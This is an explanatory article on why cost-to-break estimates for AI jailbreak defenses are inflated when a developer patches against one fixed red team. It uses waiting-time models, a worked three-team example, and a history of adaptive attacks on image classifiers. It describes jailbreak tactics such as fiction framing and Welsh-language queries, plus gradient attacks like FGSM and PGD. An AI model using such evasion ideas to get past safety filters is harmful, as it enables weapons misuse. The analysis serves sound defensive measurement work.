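# Defenses tuned against a fixed red team and inflated cost-to-break estimates

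## What a cost-to-break estimate is and how a red team produces it

A cost-to-break estimate is a figure for the effort an attacker needs to find one working attack on a system. AI developers and outside testers use such figures to describe how well a model resists misuse, for instance by someone who wants help with a chemical weapon. The figure usually comes from a red team, the people or programs assigned to attack a system and find its weaknesses before real attackers do. It can be badly misleading if the developer has spent the preceding months fixing whatever that same team found.

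In a made-up example, a company puts a filter in front of a chatbot to block questions about chemical weapons. Its red team gets past the filter in an hour by presenting the questions as dialogue from a novel. The company retrains the filter on such fiction and sends it back to the team, which now needs forty working hours to find another way through. The company reports forty hours as the cost to break the filter. Then someone who has never seen the filter asks the same questions in Welsh and gets through in an hour. The filter had always handled Welsh poorly, but the red team hadn't thought to try it, so the weakness was never fixed. The forty hours measured how long this team took to come up with its next idea.

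### The basic terms

A defense is anything the developer adds to keep a model from giving harmful help. It may be training that makes the model refuse, a filter on questions or answers, a monitor on whole conversations, or all of these together. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around the defense.

The most common score for a defense is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful, where the judge may be a person, another model or a text-matching program. (Some testers count harmful requests instead of attempts.) They argue that the rate means little unless the tester states which harmful requests the attacks used, which methods and resources the attackers had, and how the tester combined the results. On the same model, a tester who tries each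 request ten times and keeps the best result will usually report a higher rate than one who tries once.

Testers often compute the rate on an attack suite, a fixed collection of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, rewrites prompts from an ordinary safety test using known jailbreak techniques and measures how much worse the model does. It also warns that a developer can gain resilience by training the system to recognise and refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Such a system would do well on the suite, but its score would be weak evidence of how it handles attacks that look different.

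A cost-to-break estimate is a judgment of how much work it would take to find a new attack that breaks a defense. A success rate of zero on a suite of 500 existing attacks shows only that none of those 500 works.

A single harmful answer is seldom enough for serious misuse, because someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions. Testers therefore look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of prompting that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. Xander Davies, who leads this work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares it to a recipe in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of the five misuse domains tested.

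Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that succeeded against it. It is one of the main ways to patch a defense, and it turns a red team's findings directly into training data.

### Why security researchers chose effort

Measuring security by the attacker's effort is much older than language models. Cryptographers have long rated a cipher by its work factor, the computation needed to break it, and they assume that the attacker knows the design. It took longer to extend this approach to whole computer systems.

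In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) looked for a security equivalent of mean time to failure, which engineers use to describe a machine's reliability. Existing rankings, such as the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", graded systems on their safeguards, but a higher grade gave no assurance that a system would hold up better under attack. Time was also an unsuitable measure, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. They therefore replaced time with effort, which included money, elapsed hours, the attacker's experience and ability, and even earlier practice on a different system. Money counts because a larger bribe is more likely to work, even though a bribe takes no time.

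Formally, let *E* be the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. *E* is a random quantity, and the security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

gives the probability that the system survives an expenditure of *e*. The mean of *E* is the direct ancestor of today's cost-to-break figures. Littlewood and colleagues attached a condition to it that is easy to lose: the mean holds only for a stated population of attackers. They expected attackers to try the likeliest attacks first and to abandon a line that kept failing. They also asked whether, once the standard repertoire ran out, different attackers' imaginations would diverge. They left that question open. Two of them joined Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, for two experiments on the practical problems of measuring an attacker's effort and reward.

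The term comes from Stuart Schechter at Harvard. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined the Cost To Break of a system as the "lowest expected cost for anyone" to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A buyer can compare this price with the value of what needs protecting. A system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to guard $100 from a thief, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. With packaged software a thief often can, because many organisations install the same product and one vulnerability opens all of them. Schechter and Smith (2003) examined this situation in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*. A universal jailbreak on a widely used chatbot likewise lets an attacker spread the cost of finding it over many attacks.

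Counting known flaws is a poor alternative to estimating the cost to break a product. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that the number of flaws a company patches depends partly on how many people use the product, and that this number can't be known until the product has been in use for a while. He gave an invented example in which the count hurts the company that looks for flaws. One company pays outsiders to look, receives four reports and fixes all four. Its rival, which has not looked, advertises that nobody has found any flaws in its product and takes the first company's customers. Schechter similarly objected to counting security features, because competitors copy them at once, every company goes on claiming that its product is the most secure, and the hurry to add features takes time away from testing.

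Schechter also proposed a way to measure the cost, and it bears a close resemblance to what AI developers do now. The company offers a reward for every new vulnerability, repairs each one, and carries on until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the system costs at least the amount of the reward. In Ozment's illustration the reward rises steadily while nobody claims it, and after thirty-two quiet days the company can point to an unclaimed $1,018. (He adds that the unclaimed sum only approximates the true cost, because a tester also weighs risk and the bother of reporting.)

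So repairing flaws until the attacks stop was part of the idea from the beginning. The inference was sound because anyone could enter. Anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward had a reason to find it and collect, so a lack of claims was evidence about everybody who had heard of the offer. If one contracted team replaces the open offer, a lack of claims is evidence only about that team.

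Later work kept the principle but used different units. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (2005), by Greenstadt, Malan, Schechter and colleagues, proposed measuring "security strength" by the expected cost of finding a vulnerability. For language models, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses computation, so that different kinds of jailbreak can be compared at the same amount of computation. Timm and colleagues use dollars. Davies uses the hours his team needed, which he calls "a pretty rough metric", and other testers count queries to the model.

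### Three quantities that one number can stand for

Suppose a developer publishes the figure "forty hours". A reader could take it for any of these:

- **The effort this team spent.** Forty hours passed before these people, with their skills and their history with the product, found something that worked. This is an observation, and a single one, so luck plays a part in it.
- **The effort a typical fresh attacker would need.** This is an average over attackers who have not worked on the defense before, and it requires a decision about whom to include: bored teenagers, professional testers, or a state laboratory.
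- **The lowest expected effort for any attacker.** This is Schechter's Cost To Break.

The average and the minimum can be far apart. If nine of ten outside teams would need forty hours on average, and the tenth has a Welsh speaker and would need two, the average over all ten is a little over thirty-six hours and the minimum is two. The average is a fair guide if the worry is casual misuse by many unconnected people. The minimum matters far more if the worry is a universal jailbreak that somebody finds once and posts online, because everyone else can copy it without repeating the work.

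Schechter's minimum can be no higher than the expected effort of any particular team, so a red team that breaks a defense in forty hours has shown, unless it was lucky, that the cost to break is at most forty hours. This upper bound is easily misread as a lower bound ("attackers would need at least a week"). To support a lower bound, the developer would need evidence about attackers outside the red team.

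A red team that finds nothing can still produce a lower bound on the cost to break a model, but only for attackers who use the same method. When their random search found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues report a statistical lower bound on the cost for an attacker who follows their method, which combines 67 mostly public techniques. They leave out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and they say that passing their test does not guarantee a secure model.

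### The patch-and-retest loop

Most hardening of AI systems follows a cycle of attack and repair. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account from Microsoft, calls these "break-fix cycles" and recommends several rounds of them, until the system resists a wide range of attacks. With one red team throughout, the cycle runs like this:

1. The developer gives the team a version of the defense.
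2. The team attacks until something works, notes the effort, and hands over the attack.
3. The developer patches, for instance by adversarial training on the attack and on many rewordings of it.
4. The same team attacks the new version and again notes the effort.
5. Developer and team repeat steps 2 to 4 until the team finds nothing within its budget, or takes so long that the developer is satisfied. The developer reports the effort from the last round.

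In steps 2 and 3, the team's findings determine what the defense learns. From step 4 onward, the same team also tests the defense, using whatever ideas it has left after the defense has learned from all its best ones. The first round's estimate doesn't have this problem because nobody had yet fitted the defense to the team, so the hour in the opening example was a reasonable estimate of what a team like that could do. The problem starts in the second round and can grow with each later round.

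A development red team's findings are used to improve the defense. A held-out red team's findings have had no influence on the defense it tests. If both teams have similar skill and attack the same version, the inflation factor is the development team's cost divided by the held-out team's cost. In the example it is forty, assuming the Welsh speaker was about as skilled as the company's team.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a real project that used this loop. Researchers at Redwood Research trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They then collected more examples in three rounds, retraining the classifier after each round on everything collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote continuations that slipped past the classifier. In the second, a language model paraphrased those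 continuations, and in the third, contractors wrote more with a tool that suggested word substitutions. To measure robustness, the researchers had contractors attack the finished classifiers with the same tool and took the time per successful attack. They accurately limit this measure to the difficulty of finding a new failure "using particular styles of adversarial attacks".

The loop could also make the published estimate too low, if a returning team learns quickly enough to break the hardened version more easily than a new team could. Littlewood and colleagues expected a team's growing knowledge of the product to make later breaches easier, and Davies reports that his team's methods have become more sophisticated each time the defenders made progress. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on how fast the team gains new ideas compared with how fast the patches block its old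 ones.

Developers still have good reasons to work this way. The purpose of red teaming is to fix what it finds, and leaving a known hole open to keep the measurements clean would put the public at risk. The Microsoft account describes the aim in economic terms. Since nobody can guarantee that a model is safe, the practical aim is to raise the cost of an attack above what the attacker stands to gain, and each repair may raise it a little.

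Skilled teams also appear to be scarce, although direct evidence is thin. The best indication is how widely AI companies rely on a single team. Davies says his team has worked with most of the leading AI companies over two years, including OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers (filters trained to a written set of rules). He says that in both cases the team found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. In the same talk, he uses the hours his team spent on attacks to show how much safeguards have improved. He does not name the models behind those timings, so it is unclear to what extent the team was timing itself against defenses it had helped to build.

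Keeping the same red team also looks like good experimental practice. If a developer patches the defense and changes the attackers at the same time, a slower break might mean only that the new attackers are less skilled. Keeping the old team largely rules out that explanation, but the developer still cannot tell whether the defense has become harder for everyone to break or only for the team whose attacks were used to tune it.

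## How tuning against one red team inflates the estimate

Separating those two possibilities requires a model of how a red team finds attacks, and software engineers had a suitable one for bugs by the 1980s. In *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, Miller (1985) treated a program as a set of design flaws, each of which causes failures at its own average rate. Engineers remove each flaw the first time it causes a failure, so the program then fails less often. Patching and retesting an AI defense works in much the same way, with a red team provoking the failures.

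### A waiting-time model

The counterpart of a flaw is an attack family, a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness. In the opening example, fiction was one family and Welsh was another.

Suppose a team finds a working attack from family *i* at a rate of rᵢ per hour, so that a rate of 0.1 means one find every ten hours on average. The chance that the team has still not found family *i* after *t* hours is exp(−rᵢt). If finding one family has no effect on finding another, the chance that the team has found nothing at all is the product of these terms:

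P(no break by hour t) = exp(−Rt), where R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

*R* is the sum of the rates of all unpatched families. The expected time to the first break is 1/*R*. Patching a family removes its rate from the sum, so the expected time goes up.

Nobody knows the rates in advance, so the tester must estimate the mean from results. If a team works on one version for *T* hours and finds *n* separate attacks, the estimate is T/n. A single find is weak evidence. If the first break comes at hour 40, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 11 to 1,580 hours.

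*T* should also include the hours that produced no break. *RvB* (2026), which describes a loop between an automated red team and an automated defender, uses the average number of attempts per successful jailbreak. This average leaves out the effort spent on requests the model kept refusing, so it can stay low while the defense gets much better. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, include failures. Their automated attacker tries up to ten strategies on each harmful task, and they record which strategy first succeeds, if any does. They then plot the chance of a jailbreak within one strategy, two strategies and so on, which doesn't require the jailbreak rate to be constant.

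When a team finds nothing, T/n means dividing by zero, but a lower bound is still possible. Let *m* be the true mean. The chance of *T* quiet hours is exp(−T/m), and it shrinks as *m* shrinks. Setting it to 5% gives the smallest mean that a quiet test leaves plausible:

exp(−T/m) = 0.05, so m = T / ln 20 ≈ T/3

A developer whose red team finds no break in 30 hours can claim, with 95% confidence, that this team's mean time to find a break is at least 10 hours. To claim 40 hours, the developer would need the team to search for 120 hours without finding one.

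Nuclear engineers use the same rule. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) considers a reactor protection system that handles *N* simulated incidents without a failure. At 95% confidence, its probability of failing on the next incident is at most about 3/N. This bound holds only if the simulated incidents come in the same proportions as real ones. In the paper's worked example, engineers run 3,000 tests over five kinds of incident, but only six tests cover the rarest kind, which they assume makes up 0.2% of real incidents. If it actually makes up about 10%, the upper bound on the failure probability rises about fortyfold.

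Similarly, the hours a red team spends without finding a break are evidence only about attackers who would divide their time among the attack families as this team did and have about as much success.

### Three families and two teams

Suppose a defense has three open families. Team A finds them at rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 per hour. Team B is about as skilled overall but has different habits, so it finds them at rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The developer hires team A.

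The developer tunes the defense against team A, without involving team B. Team A breaks the original version after 1.6 hours on average, with an 82% chance that the attack it finds belongs to family 1. The developer patches that family. Team A's total rate drops to 0.11 finds per hour, so its next find takes about nine hours and most likely comes from family 2. The developer patches that too. This leaves only family 3, which team A finds once in 100 hours.

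| Version of the defense | Team A's mean (hours) | Team B's mean (hours) | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Family 1 patched | 9.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Families 1 and 2 patched | 100 | 3.3 | 30 |

The patches helped somewhat, since team B now needs 3.3 hours instead of 2, a 1.7-fold rise. But team A's figure rose 61-fold, and the developer has only that figure. For the final version, the inflation factor is team A's 100 hours divided by team B's 3.3, or about 30.

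That factor comes almost entirely from the patches, which removed 98% of team A's total rate but only 40% of team B's, and not from a difference in skill. Before the patches, team A was slightly faster, which on its own would give a factor of 0.8.

A developer is unlikely to pay for 100 hours of testing, so suppose it gives team A 40 hours on the final version. Team A has a 67% chance of finding nothing, in which case the T/3 rule supports a claim of at least 13 hours to break. That claim is correct for team A, but team B has an even chance of breaking the same version within 2.3 hours. The developer can therefore calculate a cautious bound correctly and still mislead anyone who reads it as applying to attackers in general.

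The size of the factor also depends on luck and on which team the developer hires. With team B, the developer would probably have patched family 3 first, then family 1 or family 2 with equal probability. If families 3 and 1 are patched, both teams need 10 hours and there is no inflation. If families 3 and 2 are patched, team B needs 10 hours and team A needs 2, so the estimate is inflated by a factor of five.

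The same effect occurs in software testing. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a 1999 technical report by Brady, Anderson and Ball, uses "Murphy's law" to mean that debugging removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests. It considers a team that spends all its tests on one tenth of a uniform program. The team measures the same failure rate as if it had run ten times as many tests across the entire program, but the other nine-tenths are as faulty as before. The report also shows that in a large program, the measured time to failure grows roughly in proportion to the testing already done. By that reasoning, a high cost-to-break estimate after many rounds may owe much to how long the team has been at work.

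### Stopping at the first quiet test

The developer's rule for when to stop tuning can also inflate the estimate, even if the patches aren't tailored to any particular attacker.

Say the red team's true mean is 10 hours, each test lasts 20 hours, and the patches leave the mean where it was. A version gets through its test with probability exp(−2), which is 13.5%. The developer patches after every failed test and tries again. Over ten such versions, all equally weak, the chance that at least one passes is

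1 − (1 − 0.135)¹⁰ ≈ 77%.

The developer then reports that an experienced team found nothing in 20 hours. If the same team started again on the same version, it would take 10 hours on average to break in.

The T/3 bound offers less protection when a developer tests several versions. Twenty hours without a break support a claim that the mean time to break is at least 6.7 hours. A version whose true mean is exactly 6.7 hours passes one such test 5% of the time, which is the risk the developer meant to accept. But if the developer tests ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

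Patches change almost nothing in a defense with a great many rare weaknesses. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) gives an extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find roughly a thousand of the bugs, or 0.1 percent, and fixing them will hardly change the failure rate.

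*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this problem for a nuclear plant. To show with 99% confidence that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, engineers needed about 4,600 consecutive failure-free demands. One proposal was to treat the system as new after a failure and repair, and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright objected that a system that kept retaking a test of fixed length would eventually pass, even if nobody ever repaired a fault.

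Their solution keeps the earlier failures on the record. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system has to get through 5,635 more, which is longer than the original test. If it comes on the very first demand, the system needs 6,634 more. A system with nine failures behind it needs 18,778 demands in total. The same approach works for red-team hours at 95% confidence. With one find on the record, the developer divides the total hours, from before and after the fix, by 4.7. (This gives no credit for the repair, and it also assumes that the repair did not make things worse.)

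The developer can tell which cause is responsible by having the same team retest the final version without any further patches. If the quiet test was luck, the team will now break in after about 10 hours. In the three-family example, it would still need about 100 hours, and only a different team would find the weakness.

### Problems that look similar

An estimate can also be too high because the red team was weak from the start. A team C that finds each of the three families at 0.01 per hour would need 33 hours to break the original version, which team B breaks in 2. Team C's estimate is far too high, but tuning didn't cause the error, because nobody has patched anything yet. The inflation factor therefore compares teams of similar skill, and it helps to know how both teams did on the original version.

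It is hard to find a fresh attacker whose skill matches the earlier red team's. When *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compared three automated attackers on one defense, their success rates were 39%, 12% and 7%. Giving attackers equal budgets doesn't make them equally skilled. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares an attacker model of that name with GPT-5.5 at the same number of calls to the target, and GPT-Red succeeds more often. If a fresh attacker as strong as GPT-Red breaks a hardened defense quickly, the developer learns that the defense is breakable but can't conclude that tuning inflated the earlier team's figure, because the fresh attacker may just be more skilled.

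Real hardening is the hardest case to distinguish from tuning against team A, because team A's results can look the same. Suppose the patches cut every family's rate to a fiftieth of what it was. Team A's mean rises from 1.6 hours to 82, close to the 100 hours in the three-family example, and team B's rises from 2 hours to 100. The defense is now fifty times harder for everybody to break, whereas in the three-family example it is 1.7 times harder for team B. The developer's records look nearly identical in both cases because they contain only team A's hours.

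Some patches block the wording of an attack but not other attacks in the same family. A filter trained on harmful questions written as dialogue from a novel may still pass the same questions written as a stage play. If the developer only replays saved attacks, the attack success rate drops to zero. Those replays are static attacks, which are fixed in advance and do not change in response to the defense. Team A would notice the problem almost at once if it were allowed to rewrite its own attacks, so exposing it doesn't require a new team.

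### How well the premises hold

Tuning against one red team inflates the estimate only if four conditions hold. The team must find some families of attacks much faster than others, and a comparable team must find a different set quickly. Patches must block the families the first team found more thoroughly than they block the rest. And the first team must not come up with new ideas fast enough to replace those the patches blocked. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and much of it comes from ordinary software.

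**Unequal rates.** Early models of software reliability gave every fault the same rate. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, let the rates vary, so early fixes help more than later ones. *Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995) calls his way of assigning the rates rather ad hoc, but experiments by Nagel, cited by Miller, support the basic idea. Nagel debugged the same program fifty times to estimate a rate for each bug. The rates fell geometrically, each a roughly constant fraction of the one before. Team A's rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 roughly follow this pattern.

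It is less clear that the rates stay constant over time. Miller warned that the model's assumptions would not hold exactly. Bugs can interact. In a NASA laboratory, a program with two bugs sometimes failed more often than expected from their separate rates. The waiting times also stop being exponential if the inputs have a "memory", as a red team's inputs do.

Automated attacks on recent language models have succeeded at a falling rate rather than a constant one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, in which an attacking model refines its prompt step by step. Of 477 successful TAP attacks on Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and by the third step the yield had fallen sharply. These are steps on individual prompts, so the pattern may not carry over to weeks of human work. If it does, T/3 is too high, because the last thirty hours of a forty-hour test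 add much less evidence than the first ten, while a new team begins with its own most productive hours.

The direct evidence that different testers find different bugs comes from experience. Brady and colleagues report that a debugging team soon reaches the point of diminishing returns, and that when the program goes to another tester, "a number of important bugs are often found quite quickly". Anderson describes the same pattern as common knowledge among testers and attributes it to individual preferences and skills. Neither account gives counts, and *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) points out that Anderson ran no experiment to validate his mathematical model. Data on AI red teams would be needed to establish how much their findings overlap.

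When attackers share what they find, a red team's estimate can be too high even if most of them resemble the team, as they may if both read the same papers and copy the same jailbreaks from the same forums. Suppose nine out of ten attackers work like team A and one works like team B. If each acts alone, team A's 100 hours is a fair estimate for nine of them. But if all ten are looking for a universal jailbreak that the first finder will post online, their rates add up to 0.39 per hour, and the first break comes after 2.6 hours on average. Ten attackers who all resembled team A would need 10 hours on average, so the one unusual attacker makes the defense fall almost four times sooner.

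Defenders also can't easily guess what the unusual attacker will try. Even an obvious guess, such as a language with little training data like the Welsh in the opening example, may be wrong. Talokar and colleagues tested AI agents in six languages besides English, and attacks did not consistently succeed more often in the languages with less training data.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined an image classifier whose developers had changed how it encodes pixels and then trained it on attacks against the new encoding. It classified 80% of the altered images correctly when tested against the same kind of attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result, then wrote an attack that got around the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. A classifier with adversarial training but without the special encoding did better, at about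 50%. The researchers attribute this to the training, which had used a comparatively weak attack and left the classifier unable to cope with a stronger one. Because the new attack was stronger as well as different, the drop reflects both its strength and its novelty. The drop in accuracy also can't be converted into the hours an attacker would need to break the defense.

The 50% also counts in favour of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues tried to break that classifier and could not undercut its developers' claims, though they note that such training gives only limited protection against other kinds of distortion. So patches can generalize to some extent. Some researchers expect much more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) argues that an automated loop of attack and repair forces the defender to learn "fundamental defensive principles" and produce general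 patches. The metrics in *RvB*, which uses the same kind of loop, cannot establish this. One is the share of harmful requests that the defense blocks when the loop's own red team attacks. Another tests whether each version still blocks attacks that this red team found in the same round or earlier ones. A defense that had merely fitted its red team would do well on both.

The estimate can stay inflated even when patches generalize. Suppose the patches for families 1 and 2 also make family 3 ten times harder for both teams. Team B now needs 33 hours to get in instead of 3.3, which is a large real benefit, but team A needs 1,000, so the inflation factor is still 30. The inflation goes away only if the patches slow down all the families about equally, including the ones the team found. Developers tend instead to close known holes completely.

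Automated attackers can produce less varied attacks as they improve. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another while the second model trained on the attacks that succeeded. Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and measured how far apart they were in meaning. After twelve rounds, this spread had shrunk by 37% to 39% in each of three runs, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen by at least 58 percentage points. Tava notes that a less varied attacker gives the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from.

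The narrowing was not steady. In two of the runs the attacks became more varied at first, and the checks after four and eight rounds did not meet Tava's criterion for a loss of diversity. The attacker earned its reward only for success, not variety, and Tava ran no comparison with a fixed defender, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loop from that of the reward. It also doesn't show how the trained defender would do against a different attacker, because it concerns how varied the attacks were.

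Human teams may instead get faster as they learn a product. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* includes a model in which people find few vulnerabilities while they study new software and many more once they know it well. The model's S-shaped curve closely fitted the records for Windows 95 and Windows NT 4.0. A returning red team is further along that curve than a new one.

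The effect of team A's experience depends on how similar the teams are. If teams A and B had identical rates for every family, and experience doubled team A's speed, the inflation factor would be 0.5, and a newcomer would need twice as long as the published figure. In the three-family example, doubling team A's speed cuts its mean time from 100 hours to 50 and the inflation factor from 30 to 15. Team A would have to become thirty times faster to cancel the effect of the patches. Learning can outweigh a small amount of tuning, but it would have to speed team A up far more to outweigh many rounds of thorough patches.

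New attack families can also appear as models gain longer memories or new tools. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) makes the related point that when the attack surface keeps growing, a defender may eventually stop each attack but never have all of them stopped at the same time. New families add to both teams' rates and could raise or lower the inflation factor, depending on which team thinks of them first.

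### When there is no inflation

The estimate is free of inflation when the factor equals one, which means that the two teams' rates, added up over the families still open, are the same. If the teams were equally fast on the original version, the patches must have taken away the same share of each team's total. The factor can come out at one, or close to it, in several ways:

- The developer has not yet used the team's findings. The first round of the loop meets this condition, and so does any test by a team whose reports the developer has left unread.
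- The two teams find every family at the same rates. Any patch then slows both of them equally, however narrow it is.
- The patches slow every family by the same factor.
- The two teams happen to be equally fast on whatever is left, as when team B's work closes families 3 and 1 and leaves only family 2, which both teams find at 0.1 per hour.
- The returning team has become faster by exactly as much as the patches favoured it. This would be a coincidence.

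If the patches close every family that either team could find, neither gets in and there is no ratio to compute.

A lucky test can mislead even when all the teams are alike, so the stopping rule needs its own safeguard. The developer has to either fix the length of the last test beforehand and report the test whatever the result, or count the earlier failures, as Littlewood and Wright do. It can do this from its own records, which also show whether the team's findings went into the defense, but the remaining conditions depend on the rates of a team it has not hired.

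## Adaptive attacks on defenses that had passed fixed tests

Machine-learning researchers have often done the work of a red team that a defense's developers did not hire. Since 2017, they have written new attacks for defenses that other groups had published with good test results, and very few of those defenses held up. Most of these studies compare a static attack with an adaptive one.

Static attacks stay the same whatever the defense does, as when a tester replays last year's jailbreaks against this year's filter. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is complete, and the attacker uses whatever they can learn about it. Athalye and colleagues add that nothing should restrict this attacker except the threat model, the stated assumptions about what attackers can see and do. Attackers can adapt by reading how the defense works, by watching how it responds to each attempt, or both.

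A defense can pass an adaptive test, as it can a fixed one, because the developer has already tuned it against the same attackers. In the three-family example, team A wrote new attacks for each version of the defense, but by the end the developer had already fixed the weaknesses that the team's best ideas exploited.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough that the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually make one by following the classifier's gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would raise or lower its error. Most of these studies give the attacker a complete copy of the model and the defense, so the attacker can compute the gradient directly.

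By 2017 several groups had turned from labelling such images correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Two of the detectors relied on a form of adversarial training, and on handwritten digits they caught nearly every image made with two simple attacks. They also caught 98.5% and 98% of the images made with the researchers' own, much stronger attack when it was designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

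Carlini and Wagner then ran the same algorithm against the classifier and the detector together. It succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than before, even though they had trained both detectors on images from this algorithm. Attacker skill can't explain the different results, because they used the same program in both tests. When the attacker worked on a copy trained on different data instead of the defender's exact model, 98% of the resulting images still fooled one of the defended classifiers.

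Adapting an attack can take more than one try. The most resistant of the ten detectors ran each image through the network many times, randomly switching off parts of it, and rejected images whose results varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then changed the quantity that the attack tries to minimise, and the new version succeeded 98% of the time. They call this the only defense of the ten that they did not completely break, because on small colour photographs it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger. The larger changes were still invisible to a person. (They also measure how conspicuous an attack is, which is a different matter from how long somebody needs to find it.)

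Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 conference, including the classifier with the unusual pixel encoding. Seven of them looked strong because they spoiled the gradient, so attacks that followed it missed weaknesses that were still there. Athalye and colleagues built attacks that replaced the spoiled gradient with a usable approximation, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

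In two of these cases, the developers misjudged how much computation a successful attack would need. One defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers tested attacks that allowed for a small, fixed set of random changes, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy against the best of them. They dismissed an attack that allowed for many more changes as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random changes, and accuracy fell to zero. The developers of a defense called PixelDefend also ruled out an attack on the complete system, partly because of the computation it would need. They claimed 46% accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. Both groups had based their estimates on the attack method they had in mind.

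Athalye and colleagues compared a final adaptive attack to testing a model on data held out from training, and urged every developer to attempt one. Developers took the advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested by their developers with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defenses.

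Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defenses they tested, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. They used only known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had designed attacks to maximise a quantity that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The developers of twelve of the defenses accepted that the new attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply.

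These developers knew their own defenses better than any outsider, so their attacks didn't fail for lack of information. They may have had less reason to persist, or they may have looked only for the weaknesses they had designed the defense to remove. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations. The study also doesn't record how often the developers had changed a defense after an attack succeeded, so it is unclear how much of each overestimate came from tuning and how much from a test that was weak to begin with. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that they broke all of them doesn't establish a failure rate for published defenses in general.

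### Training against a one-step attack

In one kind of defense the tuning is easy to observe, because it happens inside a training run. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is an attack that takes a single large step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here *x* is the image, *L* is the classifier's error on it, and ∇L is the gradient. Each pixel moves by the largest permitted amount, ε, in whichever direction should raise the error. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.

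Adversarial training with FGSM alters a batch of images to fool the network, adjusts the network to label them correctly, and repeats with the next batch. This is the patch-and-retest loop with a program as the development red team, and it can run for thousands of rounds.

A one-dimensional example shows how a network can do well in this loop and remain weak. Say an attacker can change an image by any amount *d* from 0 to 8, and the classifier's margin is

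m(d) = 3 − 2d + d²/4

The label is right while the margin is above zero and wrong when it is below.

| Change (*d*) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

At the original image, the margin falls as *d* grows, so FGSM moves in that direction and jumps straight to 8, where the label is right again. An attacker who moves two units at a time reaches 4 on the second step and finds an error. Training that checks only the endpoint of the single jump doesn't penalize the dip in between. If the limit were 1 instead of 8, the margin would fall steadily from 3 to 1.25, and the single jump would land on the point with the lowest margin within the limit.

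In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that when ε was large, networks trained on FGSM fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. When ε was small, FGSM often found nearly the same images as PGD and was a reasonable attack to train on.

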